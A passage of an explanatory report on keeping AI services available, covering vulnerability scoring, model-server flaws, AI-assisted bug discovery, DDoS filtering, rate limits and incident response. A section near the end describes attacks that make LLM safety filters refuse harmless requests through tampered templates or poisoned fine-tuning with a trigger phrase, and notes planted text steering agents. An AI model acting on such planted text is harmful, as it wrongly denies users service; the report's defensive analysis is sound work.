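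A CVSS score measures how bad an attack would be, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. An operator might have a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1% on an isolated test machine, and another with a score of 7.5 and a probability of 30% on the gateway that all customers use. It makes sense to fix the gateway first. EPSS estimates are based on past attacks, however, so they may be too low for flaws that AI has recently made easier to exploit.

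The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are already using. Federal civilian agencies have to fix these flaws by a deadline, and many companies follow the list too. *Weekly Security Brief* (Lee, 2026) lists flaws that CISA added in late October 2026. Agencies had three days to deal with a Cisco firewall error of a type that usually crashes a program, but two weeks for a logging flaw in VMware's server software. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) explains that CISA counts attempts as well as successes as exploitation, so a listed flaw hasn't necessarily harmed anybody.

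None of these systems covers latency attacks well. A prompt that makes a model write for ten minutes usually gets no CVE or score, because it doesn't exploit a bug that can be tied to a software version and patched.

### Flaws in model-serving software

The programs that run language models also have ordinary software bugs. The table gives four that could stop a server.

| Software | Class of error | Who could attack | CVSS 3.1 score | Fixed in |
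| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-48942) | Unhandled error caused by invalid input | Users with access to the API | 6.5 | 0.9.0 |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-48956) | No limit on the memory used for incoming data | Anybody who could reach the server | 7.5 | 0.10.1.1 |
| Ollama (CVE-2024-39721) | A task that never finishes | Anybody who could reach the server | 7.5 | 0.1.34 |
| NVIDIA Triton (CVE-2025-23310) | Memory corruption | Anybody who could reach the server | 9.8 | 25.07 |

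Each of these errors occurred because the server used data it should have checked first. None involves the language model itself. Triton's flaw scored highest because an attacker who can corrupt memory may be able to take over the server as well as crash it.

The lowest CVSS score, 6.5 for the first vLLM flaw, may be misleading. It applies if an attacker needs some kind of account, but vLLM doesn't require an access key unless the operator sets one. Without a key, anyone who can reach the server can crash it, which raises the score to 7.5.

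The number of people exposed depended mostly on how operators had set up their servers. Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers, accepts only local connections by default. But in 2024 the security company Oligo found 9,831 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and judged about a quarter of them vulnerable to at least one of the flaws it had reported. Blocking access from the internet would have removed most of the risk for those operators, even before they installed a patch.

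### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

A flaw in a widely used protocol can also make ordinary floods far more powerful. HTTP/2, which carries much of the web's traffic, lets a browser send many requests over one connection without waiting for each answer. Servers typically allow about 100 unfinished requests at a time on each connection. If each request takes a tenth of a second, one connection can carry at most 1,000 requests a second.

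A browser can also cancel a request, for instance when the user leaves the page. A cancelled request no longer counted towards the limit, although the server had already started working on it. Attackers who cancelled each request immediately could therefore send new ones as fast as their connections allowed.

Attackers began using this method in August 2023, and Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed it together that October. Cloudflare measured a peak of 201 million requests a second, almost three times its previous record. The botnet had only about 20,000 machines, so each sent about 10,000 requests a second on average. Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests a second. The first wave affected about 1% of requests to Cloudflare's customers.

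Web server developers responded by counting cancellations and closing connections that made too many. But in 2025 researchers published MadeYouReset, which gets around the limit by making the server cancel the requests itself. Another denial-of-service technique, the "HTTP/2 Bomb", affects several major web servers. The website Anti-Abuse lists it among the discoveries made with OpenAI's models.

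Rapid Reset has a CVSS score of 7.5, the same as the Ollama flaw, because the formula ignores how many servers a flaw affects. An operator who ranked repairs by CVSS alone would have treated the two as equally urgent.

### Inventories, fuzzing and load tests

Operators need an inventory of every machine, the programs on it and their versions, including libraries inside other programs, because they can't fix software they don't know they have. Exposure scanning checks from outside which machines accept connections from the internet. It often finds forgotten ones, such as a server left open after a short test.

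Fuzzing looks for flaws nobody has reported yet. A program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of malformed inputs to the software and records which ones crash or stall it. Random inputs rarely get past a program's first checks. If a file must begin with four particular bytes, a random guess is right once in about 4.3 billion tries, which takes five days on average at 10,000 tries a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. If the program checks the bytes one by one, the fuzzer can keep each correct byte and look for the next, so it needs about 1,000 tries. By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects this way.

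Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, and therefore denial-of-service flaws. They are worse at finding valid inputs that take too long to process, because the tester must first decide how long is too long. There is no obvious limit for a language model that writes long answers on request.

A load test measures capacity by sending more and more requests until the answers become too slow. A simple queueing model shows why the test has to go close to the limit. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, then for a single server

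average time per request = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

A server that can handle 10 requests a second takes an average of 0.2 seconds to answer a request when 5 arrive each second, 1 second when 9 arrive and 10 seconds when 9.9 arrive. Testers who ran it only at half load would learn almost nothing about how it performs in the busiest hour. The test requests also need a realistic mix of lengths, and the hardware has to match what customers use, which it did not in Microsoft's tests before its November 2026 outage.

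### Attack drills on live systems

A test copy of a service is never quite the same as the real one, as OpenAI found with its monitoring program in December 2024. Some operators therefore test the live system. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which the company described in 2011, shuts down working servers at random during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a DDoS drill, a hired team launches real floods against the service and records which ones get through.

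The drill could itself cause an outage. Before it starts, the team needs permission from the network and cloud providers, because the flood will cross equipment that other customers share. The team then increases the traffic in steps and stops if errors pass an agreed limit. If a ten-minute drill causes errors for 5% of requests, the loss is equivalent to half a minute of total downtime, or about 1% of what 99.9% availability allows in a month. Finding a serious weakness justifies that loss. But the disruption can continue after the flood stops, because users' software may keep retrying and keep the service down.

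A drill at four in the morning harms fewer people but may miss a weakness that appears only when the servers are busy. During any drill, staff may mistake a real attack for part of the exercise, so they need a quick way to check with the testers.

### AI models that search for flaws

AI models can read code, guess where it might fail and write a test to check. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws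 in practice.

The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters less for denial of service than for theft. To steal data, an attacker usually has to turn a memory error into control of the machine, which is difficult. To stop a server, an attacker may only need to crash it, and an input that causes a crash in testing is already most of an attack. Finding more flaws would therefore affect availability more than getting better at exploiting them.

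The number has grown since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and written patches for them. The model usage cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. These flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An intruder could then switch off a server, though the flaws don't let an outsider crash a chatbot.

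People still have to check and install the repairs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026), OpenAI described patching as the new bottleneck when it launched Patch the Planet, a programme to help open-source projects. Bad reports also take up time. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the volunteers and staff who handle security for the programming language PHP published 15 flaws between July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. OpenAI says that in Patch the Planet, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them.

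### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker crash a server or take it over. Researchers had shown the danger more than two months earlier, so the case is a useful test of whether early discovery helps.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of one flaw |
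| 11 August 2026 | The security company Calif reports a working attack |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches; many sites go offline |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its KEV catalog |
| 23 November | SecurityWeek reports a new flaw that reopens the same line of attack |

A human developer first noticed the flaw while repairing something else that an outside audit had found. The PHP team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. Some options would have broken existing software, others might have created new ways to cause denial of service, and nobody had shown a practical attack. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Calif then found a working attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Fixing the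 flaw became the foundation's top security priority. AI's main contribution in this case was to prove that a known weakness was dangerous, which fits Epoch AI's finding about Mythos, a different model.

The 71 days between Calif's report and the patches gave defenders time to prepare. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Linux distributors received the patch in advance and that Cloudflare turned on filters for its customers at 03:02 UTC on the day of the release.

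The secrecy failed at the end, when Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and the software company Chainguard released files containing the fix before other users could get it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers spread. Either the information had leaked earlier or those attackers had found the flaw themselves.

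Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they waited for the patches or installed them. For users, this had the same effect as a denial-of-service attack, but it can still be sensible. If a site can close for six hours to install a patch, and a break-in would take it down for three days, closing reduces expected downtime when the chance of a break-in during those six hours is above 6 / 72, or about 8%. The threshold is lower if a break-in would also expose data.

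The mass break-ins that people feared didn't happen in the first week. By 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had also captured 35 successful attacks, but on a decoy server made easy to exploit. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

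By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. For a typical site, the chance of a break-in on the first day was probably well below 8%, so many closures may have caused more downtime than they prevented. But operators couldn't have known this on the morning of 21 October, and the patches and filters may be part of why the attacks failed.

Many servers also remained exposed after the patches. PHP's developers no longer fix versions older than 8.2, most of which have at least one of the flaws. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of them on unsupported versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a newly found flaw, phpAfterShell,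 revived the attack in November even though the developers had fixed the original flaws.

### Does AI discovery favour defenders?

The case for thinking so runs as follows:

1. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, so each repair leaves attackers with fewer.
2. Defenders can search first, because developers see code before they release it and AI companies can give them the strongest models early.
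3. Attackers who search later with similar models will mostly find the same flaws.
4. Operators install the repairs before attackers can exploit the flaws.
5. AI discovery therefore reduces the number of successful attacks.

Finding all the flaws is easier in old, stable software than in software that changes quickly, such as the software used to serve AI models. Repairs can also miss related flaws, as phpAfterShell showed. Under its disclosure plan, OpenAI tries to prevent this by having AI models look for ways around a patch before its release, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

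Defenders get a head start, but it may be short. In June 2026, about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards against misuse. The PHP repair took more than two months. Zorz likewise says OpenAI's plan gives defenders less time if attackers soon have comparable tools.

The PHP case supports the idea that different searchers find the same flaws. OpenAI reported the same underlying error on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it 13 days later. Wiz's discovery was independent, but the other two weren't fully independent because Calif was using OpenAI's model. This overlap helps defenders once a patch is in place, but until then an attacker with a similar model could find the flaw too.

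The main objection is that operators install patches slowly. A patch also shows attackers what was wrong, since they can compare the old code with the new, and AI models can help turn the difference into an attack. Suppose half of all operators never install a patch, and half of the others have installed it after seven days. Then after t days

share of servers still vulnerable = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−t/7).

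If attackers need 30 days to write a working attack, 53% of servers are still vulnerable when they finish, and if AI cuts this to two days, 91% are still vulnerable. Finding the flaw early doesn't change either figure unless operators also receive the patch early or install it faster.

Giving more operators the patch early makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance these risks.

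Installing patches faster is the more direct answer. An FBI official quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* said organisations could no longer patch every quarter and had to do it continuously. But hurried patches can also cause outages, and some bank executives reportedly said theirs did in November 2026. If one update in 1,000 causes an hour of downtime, a company that installs 1,000 updates a year should expect to lose about an hour, which is more than 99.99% availability allows. Installing each update on a few servers first limits the damage but leaves the others vulnerable for longer.

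The argument is therefore strongest for large AI providers, which have engineers on duty, know what software they run and can filter attacks while they test a patch. It is much weaker for a university department that no longer has anyone updating its model server. Using AI to find vulnerabilities may well protect the large providers while making the department easier to attack.

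## Automatic filtering and load limits

Installing a patch can take days, but software can start to filter attack traffic within seconds. Automatic filters discard traffic that looks hostile. Load limits restrict how much of a service each customer can use, so they also work against attacks that the filters miss. Both can turn away legitimate users.

### From alarm to rule to removal

In mid-May 2025, a flood of up to 7.3 Tbps delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds to a single IP address at a hosting company that Cloudflare protects. Yoachimik describes how Cloudflare's software blocked the attack without human help.

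Each server copied a sample of the arriving packets and analysed the copies separately, so the analysis didn't delay the traffic. The software looked for features that many packets shared, such as the protocol, the port or the flags. It built several candidate patterns, or fingerprints, from these features and counted how many sampled packets matched each one.

The choice of fingerprint determines who gets blocked. Suppose all the hostile packets use UDP and are 512 bytes long. A filter on UDP alone would stop the attack, but it would also cut off the company's internet phone calls. A filter on both UDP and packet length would spare most of the calls, but the attacker could evade it by changing the length. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* explains that the sender's address is a poor feature to filter on when an attack has many sources. This attack came from more than 122,000 addresses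 in 161 countries.

Once enough packets matched the leading fingerprint, the software turned it into a rule and dropped every matching packet. Each server can do this without waiting for a central decision, according to Cloudflare's *Main components*. The servers also shared their best fingerprints within each data centre and around the world. In all, 477 data centres took part. The rules expired after the attack.

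Detection and filtering together take up to three seconds on average, which is about 7% of a 45-second attack. The target still needs enough spare capacity to stay available during that time.

Cloudflare filters web requests in a similar way. The samples include the page requested, the browser's description of itself and the error rate of the customer's own servers. A rule can block a matching request, make the sender pass a test, or only log the request so that engineers can see whom the rule would have blocked.

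### What each filtering tool sacrifices

With anycast, many data centres announce the same IP address through BGP, and routers deliver each packet to the nearest one in network terms. Traffic from a botnet with devices all over the world is therefore split among the data centres. Divided evenly among 477 of them, 7.3 Tbps would be about 15 Gbps each. In practice the split is uneven. About a quarter of this attack came from Brazil and another quarter from Vietnam, so the sites nearest to those devices probably received far more. A change of route can also send a user to a different site in the middle of a connection, which may cut off a chatbot's answer, whereas a web page can simply reload.

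A company without such a network can send its traffic through a scrubbing service, which discards hostile packets and forwards the rest. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *The Age of DDoScovery*, consider this more effective than filtering at the victim's own network, which would still have to receive the attack. The detour can slow every request, and the company depends on the scrubbing service's availability as well as its own. If the service inspects encrypted requests, its staff may also be able to read users' chatbot conversations.

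Blackholing is a much cruder method, in which a network operator discards everything sent to the attacked address, including legitimate traffic. This makes the address unreachable, as the attacker intended, but protects other customers who share the same link. It can make sense for a hosting company with thousands of addresses, but it makes very little sense for a chatbot with only one. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) measured amplification attacks at an exchange point, a site where networks connect to one another, and found that victims had requested blackholing in only 3.82% of the attacks. About 70% of the blackholing rules were in place before the researchers first detected the attack. Some victims had probably noticed the attack sooner, while others may have left old rules running.

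Narrower filters do less damage to legitimate traffic. *IXmon* (2020) proposes blocking only traffic from the port that the attacker is exploiting, and only from the networks that send it. Blocking memcached traffic between networks would affect few people, since companies normally use memcached inside their own. But Yoachimik warns that blocking clock readings too broadly could stop computers from setting their clocks.

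BGP Flowspec, an extension of BGP, lets an operator send filters like these to all its routers almost at once. *RFC 8955*, by Loibl, Hares and colleagues, defines the Flowspec format. A rule can select packets by features such as address, port, protocol or length, and then drop, slow or redirect them. Haas (2022) explains in *BGP Flowspec* that an internet provider can also accept rules from its customers, after checking that each rule affects only addresses the customer controls.

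Haas, who works for the router manufacturer Juniper, acknowledged that some routers don't support every kind of rule, that operators can't choose the order in which rules apply, and that a badly formed rule could break the BGP connection between routers. Citing another engineer, he added that automation can break a network at scale.

SYN cookies protect a server from SYN floods by letting it put the connection details in the SYN-ACK instead of storing them. The details and a cryptographic check have to fit in a 32-bit number, so the connection may lose optional settings that speed up transfers. Servers therefore often use cookies only when their table of half-open connections is filling up. Cookies can't help once the flood has filled the server's network link.

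A challenge is a test that the sender must pass to show that it is a real browser or a person, such as running a small calculation or solving a puzzle. Challenges stop simple attack tools but delay honest users, and some people with disabilities can't solve the puzzles. They suit a chatbot's website better than its API, because API requests come from customers' programs, which usually can't pass such a test. An API has to rely on accounts and limits instead.

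### The token bucket

Many services enforce limits with a method called the token bucket. The name is older than language models, and a token in this sense is a permit to use one unit of the service. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most b permits and refills at r permits a second. A request uses up permits, and if too few are left, the service refuses it or makes it wait. In any period of T seconds, a customer can use at most

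b + rT units.

A token bucket limits the traffic in any period to a full bucket, b, plus everything added during that period. The refill rate r sets the long-run average, and b sets how large a sudden burst can be.

A limit of "60 requests a minute" can therefore mean different things. With r = 1 and b = 60, a customer could send 60 requests at once and 120 in the first minute. With r = 1 and b = 1, the customer could send only 61 in the first minute and never more than one at a time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. A small b protects the servers from bursts, but it also restricts a legitimate program that sends ten requests when someone clicks a button and then none for a minute.

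The formula limits each customer's requests but not the total load on the service. If 10,000 customers each have a full bucket of 60 permits, they can send 600,000 requests at once without any of them exceeding the limit.

### Limits measured in tokens

The choice of unit for a load limit matters more for a language model than for a website. Suppose two customers each send 60 requests a minute, and the model takes 20 milliseconds to write each token.

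| | Customer A | Customer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per minute | 60 | 60 |
| Output tokens per request | 200 | 20,000 |
| Output tokens per minute | 12,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Time to write one answer | 4 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Requests running at once | 4 | 400 |
| Output tokens held in memory | 400 | 4,000,000 |

A limit on requests treats these customers alike, although B asks for a hundred times as much text. B's requests also run for a hundred times as long, so B has a hundred times as many in progress at once, and each holds a hundred times as much text on average. B's answers therefore take up 10,000 times as much of the KV cache. Prompts, which the table leaves out, would narrow this gap. A limit on output tokens accounts for the difference in text, but an operator also needs a limit on simultaneous requests or on memory to account for the additional memory use.

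Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. The lowest standard limits for its Fable models are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who sent all 4,000 requests could receive an average of only 25 tokens per answer, so for most uses customers would reach the output limit long before the request limit. Customer A would use 12% of the output allowance. Customer B could get five answers a minute instead of 60.

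Output limits are awkward to enforce because the provider doesn't know how long an answer will be when the request arrives. A provider could count each request's maximum length against the customer's limit in advance, but this would penalise customers who set a high maximum and rarely need it. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model writes them. This is fairer, but a customer can start many long requests before their output has been counted.

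A "ramp limit" partly closes this gap by restricting how fast usage can grow. Each minute, a customer can exceed its recent peak by a fixed step, up to the normal limit. If the recent peak is 20,000 tokens a minute and the step is 10,000, the customer needs eight minutes to reach 100,000. This prevents a hijacked account from jumping straight to its full allowance, but it also restricts a small company whose product has just become popular.

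Anthropic also starts some new customers below the standard limits and raises them as the customer builds up a history. This makes newly opened fake accounts less useful to an attacker. The input limit doesn't count text that the service has already processed and stored, so customers can send more than the limit suggests. Reusing stored text saves computation, but the text still takes up GPU memory while the model is using it.

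Spending is also limited, to $500 a month on the lowest standard tier. At the price quoted earlier for Fable 5, a customer receiving 100,000 output tokens a minute would reach that limit in 100 minutes. The API would then refuse the customer's requests until the next month unless the customer got a higher limit.

### Shedding load

Even if every customer stays within their limit, total demand can exceed the service's capacity. The operator then has to shed load, which means refusing or simplifying some requests so that it can serve the rest.

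An overloaded service can use priority tiers to decide which customers' requests to refuse. Suppose it can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 600 from paying customers and 900 from free users. If it refuses requests at random, about a third of each group's requests fail. If it serves paying customers first, all of their requests succeed and 44% of the free users' requests do. An attacker with thousands of free accounts would then mostly harm other free users. An operator could also rank requests by urgency, putting a hospital's requests ahead of a batch job that can wait until the evening.

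The service can also shorten answers or send some requests to a smaller model. If a temporary cap cuts the average answer from 600 tokens to 400, the same GPUs can produce about 50% more answers. If a smaller model needs a tenth of the computing time, moving half the requests to it reduces the load by 45%. The smaller model has to be in GPU memory already, because loading it during an emergency takes time and hardware the service can't spare. A shorter or weaker answer may be fine for someone who wants a recipe, but it can break a company's software that relies on a particular model. Customers should know when they are getting a substitute and be able to choose an error instead.

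DeepSeek shed load differently during the attacks of January 2025, when it restricted new registrations and let existing users keep their accounts.

Load shedding works poorly if programs immediately resend every refused request. Well-designed programs therefore back off, waiting longer after each failure. A program that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds makes five retries in 31 seconds, while one that retries every second makes 31. Programs should also randomize each wait, because otherwise 10,000 programs that failed at the same time will all retry at the same time.

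The software also has to check why a request failed. Chen (2026) notes that Anthropic returns error 429 when a customer has exceeded its own limit and 529 when Anthropic's capacity is full. A 429 often includes the number of seconds to wait. If the customer has reached its monthly spending limit, the error is still 429 but doesn't include a waiting time, and retries will fail until the limit rises or the month ends. Attackers can ignore these errors and waiting times, so back-off reduces the load from honest customers but doesn't stop an attack.

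### Do defences have to be automatic?

In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare argues that only automatic defences are fast enough. With the company's figure for the third quarter, the argument has these steps:

1. Most attacks are short. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of network-layer attacks ended in under ten minutes.
2. People take longer than that to notice an attack, understand it and respond.
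3. The after-effects of a short attack, such as unstable routes and failing applications, can last for hours or days.
4. A defence that waits for people will therefore usually act after the damage is done.

Cloudflare sells automatic defence, so it benefits from this conclusion. Hiesgen and colleagues examined 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks, including one of Cloudflare's, and concluded that the reports' main purpose was to promote the use of DDoS protection. Some of the reports contained figures selected to make the threat look worse. Several of the researchers worked for Netscout or Akamai, which also sell such protection, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

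The 96% figure may well be accurate, but it is a share of attacks, not of harm. The other 4% of 18.2 million attacks is about 730,000, or nearly 8,000 a day. If 96 out of 100 attacks lasted two minutes and the other four lasted two hours, those four would account for 71% of the total time under attack. The longest sustained Mirai attack that Cloudflare recorded in the quarter lasted 49.7 hours, from 19 to 21 August, which left plenty of time for people to respond.

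A long campaign can also look like many short attacks when each attack is counted separately. In *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, Arora, Bohrer and colleagues describe more than 100 very large attacks over about a month. Each may have been too short for a person to stop, but after the first few, engineers could prepare for the next. The attacks that visibly disrupted AI companies were also long. OpenAI's incident in November 2023 stayed open for more than 25 hours, and DeepSeek had trouble for days. Short attacks on these companies may have passed without public notice.

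The durations also come from a network that usually blocks attacks within seconds. Attackers who see no effect may give up, so the same attacks might last longer against a company without protection.

The evidence that people respond slowly is stronger. When a DDoS attack disrupted Microsoft's cloud service on 30 July 2024, staff noticed a problem within two minutes but did not confirm the congestion and start their standard playbook until 12:55 UTC, 70 minutes after the disruption began, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Cloudflare offers no measurements for the third premise, but it is plausible, since retries can keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone.

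The argument is convincing for large floods, because an attack like the one on Tencent grows too fast for any engineer to respond. It is much weaker for latency attacks, which build up over minutes and are easily mistaken for legitimate use by detectors. In those cases, software can slow a suspicious account immediately and let a person decide whether to close it.

### When the defence denies service

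An automatic defence can also cause or worsen the outage it is meant to prevent. Microsoft's DDoS protection activated during the July 2024 attack, but Microsoft said an error in it "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it" (quoted in The Stack, 2024). The disruption lasted almost eight hours. According to INCIBE's *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services*, it affected services including the Azure portal, which customers use to manage their cloud services, and parts of Microsoft 365.

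A faulty filter brought down Cloudflare's whole network in March 2013. The company was defending a customer's name servers when its analysis tool reported attack packets between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long, which was impossible because Cloudflare's network didn't carry packets above 4,470 bytes. An employee nevertheless made a rule from the output, and Flowspec sent it to the routers. The rule should have matched no packets, but the routers used up all their memory and crashed, according to Prince's *Today's Outage Post Mortem*. Some data centres came back on their own but failed again when traffic for the entire network reached them, a weakness of anycast. Staff had to phone data centres and ask people there to restart routers by hand. Service returned after about an hour.

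In August 2020 another Flowspec rule disrupted the American internet provider CenturyLink for more than four hours. The company blamed an "offending flowspec announcement" that interfered with BGP, in a notice quoted in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020). Prince (2020), in *August 30th 2020*, speculated that a loop could have kept the network down. A router would receive the rule and block BGP, which would cut it off from the source of the rule. It would then drop the rule, reconnect and receive it again. Prince also speculated that CenturyLink might have been trying to stop an attack. He measured a 3.5% fall in worldwide traffic during the outage.

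Not all of these cases are evidence against automation. A person approved the impossible rule in 2013, and on another occasion Cloudflare's staff misapplied a rate limit after fighting an attack all night, according to Prince in *Post Mortem*. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person is tired or has no time to think. In each of the Flowspec cases, a single rule reached a whole network almost at once. The data a defence relies on can fail in the same way, as Cloudflare's bot-detection file did in November 2025.

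Most wrongful blocking is mundane. For example, a rule against one address can cut off a whole office that shares it, and a general limit on UDP can disrupt phone calls, games and virtual private networks. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) simulated blocking every network whose share of malicious traffic passed a threshold. At some settings, a stricter threshold blocked more innocent traffic with almost no further reduction in malicious traffic.

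Attackers can also use a defence to get someone else blocked. *Internet Protocol Black Holes* describes how an attacker could send a burst of packets with the victim's address as the sender, so that an automatic scanner blacklists the victim. This works only if the scanner blacklists addresses without verifying them. An attacker can't forge the address on a web request, but can still get victims blocked by misbehaving from a proxy or virtual private network they also use. An account-based limit avoids both problems, although text planted in a document can make an honest customer's agent exceed it.

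### False positives in a safety filter

Many AI services use a second model as a safety filter that checks each request for harmful content. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an attacker can make such a filter reject harmless requests. In one version, the attacker alters the template that a user's software adds to every request, either by exploiting a flaw in the software or by tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The user's question stays the same, but the filter receives it along with text that triggers a refusal.

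The attack made Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, block more than 97% of harmless requests when the attacker had full access to the filter's internals and put the added text at the end of each request. Later versions of the filter were more vulnerable. Averaged over seven test settings, the attack made the first Llama Guard block 76% of requests and the third block 93%.

Commercial models resisted the attack better. Attackers without access to the model's internals could block 85 to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3 when the attack text had a fixed position, but fewer than 16% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model harder to fool. GPT-4o doesn't reason separately before it answers, so the difference may have another cause, such as broader training.

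In another version, the attacker corrupts the model through its fine-tuning data. This blocked up to 78% of requests on GPT-3.5, but reaching 78% also required a trigger phrase in each request. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o was 12.5%.

An attacker who can change files on someone's computer could break the program directly, but attacking through the filter is harder to notice because the user sees polite refusals and may blame the provider. The provider may not notice either, since its logs may record refusals as successes, as with jamming. The attack affects only one user unless many people install the same template or the attacker corrupts a model they share.

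The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tested were of little use. They made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of harmless ones. Other attacks slow the filter. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted text increased delays up to 148-fold, and other agents that shared the filter had to wait.

### Staged rollout, expiry and human review

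Operators can limit the harm from a bad rule by introducing it in one place first. In July 2024, Microsoft applied its corrected defences in Asia and Europe, checked that they worked and then extended them to the Americas, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft*. After the 2013 outage, Prince said that Cloudflare would look at ways to send rules only to the data centres that needed them.

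Staging takes time that an operator doesn't have during a flood. If engineers watch each of three stages for five minutes, most attacks will be over before the rule reaches the last stage. A reasonable compromise is to stage changes to the filtering software, which are rarely urgent, and let tested software create narrow rules immediately. The software can also check each rule before using it. A check that rejects rules for packets larger than the network can carry takes a fraction of a second and would have prevented the 2013 outage.

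Expiry limits how long a mistaken filter lasts. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of users for ten minutes is equivalent to six seconds of total downtime. If nobody removes it for a week, that rises to about 101 minutes, more than twice the monthly allowance at 99.9% availability. Cloudflare's rules expire once no more traffic matches them, which works well when they match only the attack. But a rule that also matches ordinary customers could stay active as long as those customers keep trying to connect. A maximum lifetime, after which the system has to detect the attack again, would prevent this.

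Engineers can then review a sample of blocked requests, restore access for customers who lost it and adjust the rule before the next attack. Cloudflare's customers can lower a rule's sensitivity after a false positive, using log mode to find a suitable level. When a safety filter refuses many requests, Zhang and colleagues advise users to check by hand what their software is sending. Reviewers will miss many mistakes if blocked users can't report them, so the complaint form shouldn't sit behind the same filter.

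## Incident response by learned policies and AI agents

An automatic filter can stop a flood of traffic by itself, but when an intruder has taken over some of a company's servers, somebody has to find out which ones, cut off the intruder's access and restore the service safely. Security engineers call this work incident response. Most operators do it by hand or with fixed rules, and researchers are building software that decides for itself what to do next.

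### The stages of a response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard American guidance, which NIST had last revised in 2012. It sorts the work into six functions. According to CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response*, govern, identify and protect are preparation, while detect, respond and recover deal with the incident itself. Handling a single incident involves five stages, illustrated below with an attack in which someone uses a stolen customer key to fill a chatbot's GPU memory with long requests.

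| Stage | Aim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Notice the incident and find out how far it extends | Token counts jump on one account, and staff look for others like it |
| Contain | Stop the harm from growing | Suspend the key |
| Remove the cause | Take away whatever made the attack possible | Find out how the key leaked and issue a new one |
| Recover | Return to normal service | Clear the leftover requests and restore the customer's access |
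| Learn | Make a repeat less likely | Limit simultaneous requests per account |

The stages of incident response can overlap. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, note that filtering traffic during a denial-of-service attack often contains the attack and shuts out the attacker in one step. Responding to an intruder inside the network usually takes several steps, such as isolating machines, removing malicious software and changing passwords.

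### Playbooks and systems that choose their own steps

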